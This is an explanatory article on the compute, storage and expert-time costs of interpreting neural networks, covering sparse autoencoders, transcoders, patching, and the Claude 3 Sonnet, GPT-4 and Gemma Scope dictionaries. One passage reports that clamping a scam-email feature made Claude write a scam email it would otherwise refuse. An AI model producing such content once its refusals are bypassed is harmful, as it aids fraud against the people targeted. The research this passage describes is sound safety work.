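# The cost of interpreting neural networks: computing power and expert time

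## What interpreting a network involves and where the costs arise

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process. Developers design that process but not the resulting capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities. To interpret a network is to find out what its internal numbers represent and how they combine to produce the output. Researchers hope to use that knowledge to spot dangerous reasoning in a deployed model or to predict what a model will do in untested situations. The work takes computing power and the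 time of people who can read the results, and the balance between the two depends on the method and the size of the network.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research now concerns large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It learns by next-token prediction, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as predicting which token is statistically most likely to follow a given sequence.

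The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's list to another's. A head might carry a name from the start of a sentence to the point where the name has to appear again. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the list to its original length. The numbers between the nonlinear function and the second matrix are the neurons.

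Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to it, so that if x is the list at one token, a layer does this:

x → x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs) → x + (output of the MLP)

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token, such as the residual stream halfway through the layers.

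Every part adds to the same sum, so the final scores split exactly into one direct contribution from each head and each MLP. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full. It can be used to investigate which component did what, but it does not settle the question, because a head can also act indirectly by changing what later layers compute.

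The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one. The researchers expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

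### Why single neurons were thought to be hard to read

The obvious way to start is to take the neurons one by one and look at which inputs make each of them respond. In image models this sometimes works, and researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. In language models it seemed to work rarely, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. (Some later work finds that neurons are readable after all.)

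In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one concept is present, others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if concepts are rare, because two of them seldom appear together.

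They tested the idea on a tiny network that had to represent five concepts with two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80 percent of the inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, though they thought it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

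Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that concepts can sit at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, so that each neuron responds to a mixture. With or without superposition, the practical advice is to look for directions rather than neurons. If a layer in superposition holds more concepts than its activation has dimensions, the tool must also be able to find more directions than dimensions, which older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do.

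### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, meets that demand by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. This set is called the dictionary, its size is the dictionary's width, and each unit is called a feature. The equations below follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a production model of the AI company Anthropic.

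Let x be an activation with D numbers, and let F be the width. The encoder computes how strongly each feature i is active:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of D learned weights, and the dot product eᵢ · x measures how far the activation points along it. The learned number aᵢ shifts the threshold at which the feature switches on. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so most features stay off for most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

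x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts e, a, d and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up for fewer active features. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

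The penalty also favors weak activations, even when a feature's direction is right, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Several newer designs avoid this. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token. All designs can produce dead features, which never activate on a large sample of text and waste the computing power spent on them. The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, so having a million features in the dictionary does not mean there are a million concepts in the model, as Shi and colleagues stress.

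### Transcoders, circuits and patching

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP layer, using a sparse network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Its loss differs from the SAE's only in the first term, which compares the prediction with the MLP's real output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also helps predict the MLP outputs of all later layers.

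*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that transcoders, which are trained to imitate MLP layers, let researchers reuse part of a circuit calculation across inputs. On a given token, feature i in one layer directly contributes fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ) to feature j in a later layer, where fᵢ(x) is feature i's activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector and eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector. The factor dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can compute it once for all inputs. With SAEs on either side of a real MLP, both factors change with every input. The formula's accuracy depends on how closely the transcoders imitate the MLPs, and it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

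A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. To find one, researchers often use activation patching, in which they replace one internal activation with its value from another input and measure the change in the output. In the example Zhang and Nanda (2023) give in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", with all activations saved, and then on the same sentence about the Colosseum. A third run repeats the Colosseum sentence with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the third run outputs "Paris" and the second doesn't, the component probably matters for the answer.

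### The six costs

Interpretability work has six kinds of cost, measured in different units. Two of these units are the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, and the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Cost | Unit | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | GPU-hours, and bytes of storage | tokens, model size; for storage, tokens, layers saved and activation length |
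| Training dictionaries | FLOPs or GPU-hours | tokens, activation length, width, layers |
| Running interventions | forward passes | components, token positions, prompts, behaviours |
| Labelling features | calls to a language model | features |
| Expert judgement | person-hours | features and circuits reviewed, behaviours |
| Running tools on live traffic | extra FLOPs per token served | traffic, layers watched, number of probes or width |

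Collecting activations means running the network over a large body of text and saving the intermediate values it computes. One forward pass produces the activations for every layer, so saving more layers adds little computing but a great deal of storage. An activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes, so a billion tokens take about 8 terabytes per layer. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, note that dictionaries of different widths and designs can share one collection, so the forward passes need not be repeated for each one.

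The token count has to be high because some concepts are rare. If a concept appears with probability p at each token, a sample of U independent tokens misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears once in a million tokens, a sample of a million misses it 37 percent of the time, and a sample of ten million almost never does. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but finding rarer concepts still requires larger samples.

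During training, the encoder multiplies D numbers by weights for each of F features, and the decoder has about as many weights, so total compute grows with tokens × D × F. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that, for a fixed D, compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps. Larger models have longer activations, and if F stays a fixed multiple of D, the compute per token grows with the square of D. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same square law for image generators.

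A dictionary can easily have more parameters than the layer it explains. In the standard design, an MLP with 4D neurons has 8D² weights and the attention heads have about 4D², while an SAE has about 2DF, so the SAE is larger once its width F exceeds 6D. Sharkey and colleagues observe that dictionaries typically have more parameters than the layer, and they leave open whether the relative cost rises or falls as models grow. Covering the whole model requires one dictionary per layer. A CLT needs more decoders, because each layer's features need a separate set of directions for every layer they write to. For 50 layers of equal width, that makes 1,275 sets, compared with 50 for ordinary transcoders.

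The computation needed for interventions can be counted in forward passes, because every patch needs its own. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives this as the main drawback of the method, since each layer and position takes a full additional pass. For n examples and k components, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the total on the order of n × k passes. In a model with 50 layers of 50 heads each, patching every head on 100 pairs of prompts takes 250,000 passes. Patching each head separately at each of 20 token positions takes five million. If the researcher patches neurons instead of heads, and the model has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream with four neurons per dimension in each layer, the same experiment takes about 1.6 billion. Each pass also takes more computation in a larger model.

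Attribution patching reduces the computation by using gradients to estimate all the patches for a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass, though Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that the estimate can miss components that matter. Researchers also need to test the candidate components they find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates exploratory sweeps, which patch components one at a time, from confirmatory experiments, which patch many at once to see whether a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. Confirmatory experiments bear on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes.

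A trained dictionary is a numbered list of unlabelled directions, one for each feature. In automated labelling, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it. A model is then called again to score how well the description fits. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus do the scoring on a scale from 0, for a feature irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies it. The number of calls grows with the number of live features and hardly depends on the size of the model under study, except that larger models tend to get wider dictionaries.

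People are needed when a machine-generated label is not enough. To test whether transcoder features are as easy to understand as SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled a random sample of both, looked at the passages that activated each feature, and recorded whether they could see a pattern before checking which type it was. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features, and faster processors do not shorten it. Circuit analysis also requires human work. Zhang and Nanda re-examined a circuit that other researchers had already mapped and found that patching heads one at a time missed some of its critical parts. They concluded that a full account needed both a more targeted form of patching and extensive manual inspection.

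The number of behaviours studied mostly affects the cost of interventions and expert time. Once a dictionary is trained and labelled, it can be reused for any behaviour its features cover. A circuit explains one behaviour, so each additional behaviour needs new prompts, patches and reading.

All of this work comes before a tool goes into use, but a tool that monitors a running model also adds computation to every token the model serves. The linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one chosen property from activations, adds the least. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the most basic way to build one: have the model process a concept such as cats in many contexts, then use the average of the activations as the direction for cats. A probe needs about D multiplications per token, while the encoder of an SAE at the same layer needs D × F, so an SAE with a million features takes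 about a million times as much computation to run as one probe. However, someone has to name the probe's property in advance and collect examples of it, and the probe may fail in contexts that the examples left out. As Shi and colleagues point out, a successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activation. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

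## Sparse autoencoders on one layer: Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Before 2024, researchers had trained SAEs mainly on small language models. Anthropic's earlier result came from a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work, or stay affordable, on a model in commercial use. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did the same for one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

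### What the two teams trained

The Anthropic team trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer has neurons, so an SAE on it takes less compute to train and run. A concept that several earlier layers represent jointly can also appear there as one direction. The team also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

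The OpenAI team took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected to find many concepts in activations that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens, and acknowledged that such short passages might not show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They ran many of the supporting tests on GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019.

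| Model | Width | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The Claude dictionaries contained features for famous people, countries, and errors in computer code. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and also to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. To test whether features affect behaviour, the researchers clamped them, holding a feature at a chosen value while the model ran. When they clamped the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Doing the same with a scam-email feature made Claude write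 a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. The team also measured which features contributed to particular answers, using versions of the patching methods covered in a later section.

Templeton and colleagues report that once a dictionary exists, it usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts to find the features relevant to a new question. In a few case studies, they built linear probes from the same handful of examples that had been enough to locate a feature. They could not interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer the model. The comparison is weak evidence about probes built from large sets of examples, and the researchers did not claim otherwise.

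### Dead features and OpenAI's two fixes

Training adjusts a feature's weights only on tokens where the feature is active, because when its activation is zero, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the reconstruction. A feature that stops activating therefore tends to stay inactive, or "dead". In the standard design, the encoder still computes a dead feature's dot product for every token, so a dead feature takes as much compute as a live one. About 22 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary ended up dead. That dictionary took eight times as much compute per token as the 4-million-feature dictionary but had only about four times as many live features.

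Both teams counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on 10 million tokens. In very wide dictionaries, this test probably overstates somewhat how many features are wasted. A feature that activates on one token in 10 million has roughly a 37 percent chance of being counted as dead, and a dictionary with tens of millions of features should contain some that are this rare.

In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died when the team took no steps to prevent it. One of the two changes that accounted for most of the improvement was to start every feature with its encoder weights and decoder direction pointing the same way, so that the feature initially switches on for activations that contain the direction it will add. Training can then move the two apart.

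The other change is an extra term in the loss, called AuxK. During training, the program flags every feature that has not activated for some set number of tokens, typically 10 million. For each token it then takes the error that the live features leave behind, e = x − x̂, and uses the dead features that respond most strongly (typically 512 of them) to build a reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss is:

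loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

The constant α is typically 1/32. The second term trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. It reuses the encoder's results, so it adds about 10 percent to the compute.

With both changes, the 16-million dictionary ended up with more live features than Anthropic's 34-million one. The comparison is rough because the two SAEs were trained on activations from different models at different depths. Anthropic's researchers also tried the TopK design and reported a significant benefit over their standard SAEs in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A training recipe published there also relies on the starting weights to keep features alive, setting them so that roughly 10,000 features are active on each activation at the start of training.

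### What one training token costs

Training compute per token grows with D × F, the activation length times the width, and counting the operations gives the constant. Multiplying a list of numbers by the encoder's or the decoder's weights takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2DF FLOPs. OpenAI's design needs six operations of this size for every token:

1. The encoder computes how active each feature is.
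2. The decoder builds the reconstruction.
3. The error passes back through the decoder to show how each feature's activation should change.
4. A second backward step shows how the decoder's weights should change.
5. A third does the same for the encoder's weights.
6. A last one does it for an offset that the SAE subtracts from the activation before encoding.

If all six are dense, meaning that they use every weight, the total is:

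training FLOPs per token ≈ 6 × 2DF = 12 × width × activation length

Anthropic's encoder has no such offset, so its total would be nearer to 10DF. Still, 12DF is a reasonable approximation, since it matches the common rule that training a network takes about six FLOPs per weight per token.

Neither company published the size of its model, so the formula can only be illustrated with an invented case, such as an SAE with 34 million features trained on activations of 4,096 numbers. Training it would take 12 × 33,554,432 × 4,096, or about 1.65 trillion, FLOPs per token. A forward pass of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about two FLOPs per parameter, or 16 billion per token. Training the SAE on one token therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as running the model on it, and collecting the activations accounts for only about 1 percent of the total. On OpenAI's 40 billion tokens,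 training the SAE would take about 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs. The ratio is lower for larger models, because the computation for a forward pass grows roughly with the square of the activation length, while the computation for an SAE with a fixed number of features grows in proportion to it.

The SAE in this example has about 275 billion weights, 34 times as many as the model it was trained to interpret, and they would not fit on one graphics processor. Gao and colleagues had the same problem and split their largest dictionary into 512 parts that trained in parallel. Because only k features are active on each token, they also skipped the inactive features' weights in every operation except the encoder's first pass. In theory this reduces compute sixfold, from 12DF to 2DF. The encoder's first pass accounted for much of the remaining compute. The team reported that a naive implementation could be ten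 times slower than theirs at the largest scale. A later section covers ways to make the encoder itself sparse, for instance by sending each token to only one part of the dictionary.

Storing and shuffling the data is a separate problem. For one layer, 40 billion activations of length 4,096 take up about 330 terabytes. Activations from the same passage are similar, so researchers shuffle them all before training, and at this size the shuffle has to run across many machines. In a post for engineers, Anthropic used the shuffle as an example of why it expected engineering to be one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability. Collecting activations has since become practical for very large models. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, collected 3 billion in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At one activation per token, collecting 40 billion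 would take about 13 nights at that rate.

### How the error falls with compute

With a fixed amount of compute, a wider dictionary means fewer training steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many small SAEs to find the best split at each compute budget. At the best splits, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase cut it by about the same proportion. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The team used these curves to set the length of the 34-million-feature run and to choose learning rates for the larger runs without experimenting at full scale.

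The Anthropic team had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they called the loss an imperfect proxy and had no direct measure of interpretability to optimise instead. The scaling laws therefore show how to get a low loss with little compute, but a low loss does not guarantee interpretable features.

OpenAI's results show how quickly the returns diminish. Gao and colleagues measured error on a scale where 1 is the result of always guessing the average activation and 0 is a perfect reconstruction. If C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted is:

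error ≈ 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

An SAE that used a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have an error of about 0.31. With 100 times as much compute, the error would be about 0.24. Halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. If the curve held far beyond the runs it is based on, an SAE that used as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still have an error of about 0.15.

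The constant 0.09 surprised the researchers, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything. They guessed that activations contain some components with little structure, much like random noise, which a dictionary of directions can hardly compress. To test this, they trained SAEs on random noise of the same length as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell far more slowly with width than it did on the real activations.

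Power laws of this kind also appear outside very large models. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained small SAEs on numerical summaries of about 420,000 scientific abstracts. The error fell as a power of the training compute, with exponents between −0.11 and −0.16. Their fits had no constant term, so the exponents are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

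Gao and colleagues doubted that dictionaries should be chosen by error per unit of compute, because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily and people want an SAE for its features rather than its reconstructions. They therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, the point where more tokens no longer help. The number of tokens this took grew with the width n as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. Compute per token is proportional to n, so total compute grew as about n^1.6 and n^1.65 respectively. Training a dictionary ten times as wide to convergence therefore takes about 40 to 45 times as much compute.

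The researchers noted that this pattern must eventually break down. If the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than width, the number of tokens each feature can learn from shrinks towards zero. They lacked the compute to train the 16-million dictionary to convergence, so they could not check how far the pattern holds. They also tested this dictionary during training on 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a language, to see whether single features matched known concepts. Matching features began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run.

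Training an SAE also takes more compute when the model under study is larger, because the activations are longer, the SAE needs more features, and the extra features need more training tokens. The OpenAI team trained SAEs on a family of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and whose pretraining compute spanned about six orders of magnitude. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and widening the dictionary reduced the error less.

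### What the SAE leaves out of GPT-4

An error of 0.24 is hard to interpret by itself, so Gao and colleagues also measured how the missing part affects GPT-4's predictions. They replaced the activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the remaining layers on those. This increased GPT-4's loss on next-token prediction.

Researchers usually grade such an increase in loss by comparing it with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. The 16-million dictionary scored 98.2 percent on that scale, but setting the residual stream to zero harms the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to pretrain a language model to the same loss as the altered GPT-4, which was 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

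Passing the activations through the SAE raises GPT-4's prediction loss to that of a model pretrained with a tenth of the compute. This does not mean that the SAE captures only a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The altered GPT-4 also may not fail at the same things as a smaller model. The lost performance is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit a model by reading its features, since whatever they are looking for could be in the part that the SAE dropped. Replacing the activations at every layer, instead of just one, would presumably do more damage, because each reconstruction adds its own error.

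A low loss would not show that a dictionary's features are meaningful either. Gao and colleagues gave the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1, which could have a separate feature for every possible activation and so reconstruct each one perfectly while explaining nothing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that many features in its real dictionary activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode.

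### Why rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing features more directly. They gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept in the phrase.

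In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature was related to how often it appeared in the training text. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had features, and those that appeared rarely or never did not.

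They then measured the pattern for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. In each of the three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was roughly the same across the groups, and slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That frequency was about once in a million tokens for the 1-million dictionary and about once in 12 million for the 34-million dictionary, which had 12 million live features.

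The researchers speculated that this may be related to Zipf's law, which holds that in many populations the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, and a dictionary covers the most common ones first, then reaching concepts one-tenth as frequent takes about ten times as many features.

Under the rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live features. The dictionary would need nearly 3 billion features in total if 65 percent of them died, as in Anthropic's largest run, or 1.1 billion if 7 percent died. If training needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn its feature, the number of training tokens must also grow in proportion to the number of features. Concepts ten times as rare would then need ten times the width and ten times the tokens, and so a hundred times the compute.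 OpenAI's measured exponents imply a smaller increase, of 40 to 45 times, but they come from a range where tokens did not yet have to grow as fast as width.

This rule may not hold for abstract concepts, because the researchers tested only concepts that a single word names without ambiguity. They estimated frequency by searching a sample of text for the word, which overstated the frequency of elements like lead, whose names have other meanings. They also could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in Claude's pretraining text mattered, because the two texts were so similar that a concept rare in one was rare in the other. If the SAE's text is the one that matters, researchers might find a particular rare concept with a much smaller dictionary by training on text that is rich in it.

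The reconstruction can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify.

### Would finding every feature cost more than training the model?

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model did. In its public announcement, Anthropic called this "cost-prohibitive". OpenAI estimated that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features. None of these statements came with a calculation, but the cost formula makes it possible to check them.

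Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token for both a transformer and a dense SAE. One layer of a standard transformer has about 12D² weights, and its SAE has 2DF. If every layer gets its own SAE, the number of layers cancels out, leaving:

SAE compute ÷ pretraining compute ≈ (F ÷ 6D) × (SAE tokens ÷ pretraining tokens)

With 34 million features and activations of 4,096 numbers, as before, the first factor is about 1,365. Suppose that pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and that each SAE trains on 40 billion. The second factor is then 1/375, and the SAEs together take about 3.6 times as much computing power as pretraining. With OpenAI's sparse code at its theoretical best, they take about 0.6 times as much. So in this example, whether the statement is true for dictionaries of the size Anthropic had trained depends on the quality of the software.

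Even with the sparse code, training the SAEs takes more compute than pretraining once each layer has more than roughly 45 million features. At a billion features per layer, it would take about 160 times as much compute as pretraining if tokens grew as n^0.65, and about 540 times as much if tokens grew in proportion to width. No plausible improvement in software alone would make the project feasible at that width. Anthropic's statement therefore depends mostly on whether a layer of a production model has hundreds of millions of features or more.

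The main evidence for such numbers is that some London boroughs had no feature, and that rarer concepts tended to need wider autoencoders before they got one. Both findings support the claim that 12 million live features were too few for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they don't show how many would be enough. The researchers said they had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had reached it.

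The calculation also assumes a new dictionary for every layer. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of one layer's stream is still there in the next, and separate SAEs probably relearn many of the same features. A method that shared features between layers would avoid this repetition. Templeton and colleagues also suggested reducing the computation with more efficient SAE designs, such as a mixture of experts, and with methods that learn rare features from less data. Having fewer dead features would help too, and OpenAI showed within weeks that this was possible.

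Another assumption is that every concept needs its own feature. If a model represents most rare concepts as combinations of common ones, as in the New York City example, a much smaller dictionary could describe them, but someone would then have to interpret the combinations.

It is also unclear whether a model has a fixed number of features to find. Features in a small dictionary often split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary became two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. Larger dictionaries also contained features with no counterpart in smaller ones, including a group about earthquakes, so not all of the additional features came from splitting. But if splitting continues indefinitely, no dictionary is ever complete, and the resources needed to find "all the features" depend on how fine a description the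 researcher wants. Templeton and colleagues wondered whether getting all the features was "even the right frame".

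## Sparse autoencoders on every layer: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

A dictionary for one layer lists the features active in that layer. Following a computation from the prompt to the answer requires dictionaries for all the layers in between. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of two small models whose weights anyone can download, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. (The names give the approximate number of parameters, in billions.) *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) explained that the cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry.

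Gemma Scope trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, which makes 204 sites. Each site has one SAE with about 16,000 features and a wider one, with about 66,000 features for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B, for a total of 408 SAEs. With extra SAEs at selected layers, a few of which have about a million features, the release contains more than 30 million features. Gemma Scope trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

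Gemma Scope's 30 million features are spread over the whole model, so each layer gets relatively few. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about as many at a single layer. If the rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude also holds for Gemma, a dictionary with 131,000 features will usually miss concepts that appear less than about once in 131,000 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that many of the 30 million features are probably duplicates.

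Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more at the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs. The team attributed this to the residual stream's role as the channel between layers. A single MLP adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error overall.

### Two figures for the same compute

Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the project used over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. Google DeepMind's announcement (2024), also titled *Gemma Scope*, put it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree when converted to FLOPs, at about six per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving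 LLM Robustness* (2026).

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20 percent of that is 6.3 × 10²².
- Gemma 2 9B: 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15 percent of that is 6.5 × 10²².

Gemma 2 9B has far fewer parameters than GPT-3 but saw so many more tokens that it took more compute to train.

The 15 percent excludes the compute for distillation labels. In distillation, a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* identifies the larger model here as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. If it labelled all 8 trillion tokens, its forward passes would have taken about as much compute as training the 9B model. Counting them would cut the SAEs' share to about 7 or 8 percent.

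The formula for dense SAE training, 12 × width × activation length FLOPs per token, gives a similar total. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 numbers, so training a dictionary with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Training one such dictionary on the residual stream after each of the 42 layers takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than half a percent of the model's pretraining compute.

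Most of the compute goes to training many SAEs and to making some of them very wide. Covering the other two sites in each layer triples the number of SAEs. At each site and width, the team also trained several versions with different numbers of active features, partly because the field had no agreed measure of which is best. Including these versions, the release has more than 2,000 SAEs, or about five for every combination of site and width. Adding up all the sizes gives about 5.8 × 10²² FLOPs, a little under both published figures. About 30 percent of that goes to the million-feature SAEs, although they cover only three layers of each model.

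Training the 131,072-feature dictionary takes 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so one version trained on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The whole project would take roughly 35,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s if they ran at half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second.

### Storing the activations

The team saved the activations to disk before training. The space needed is:

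bytes = tokens × activation length × bytes per number × sites

Gemma Scope used four bytes per number. One site in Gemma 2 9B needs 8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes, or about 115 terabytes, so the model's 126 sites need about 14.5 petabytes. The 2B model has 78 sites and activations of 2,304 numbers, which need another 5.7 petabytes. The total is about 20 petabytes, or 18 pebibytes (PiB). Lieberum and colleagues reported about 17 PiB for the same data. Their full total was about 20 PiB, because some SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, a few covered the 27B model, and the team kept a reserve of extra tokens.

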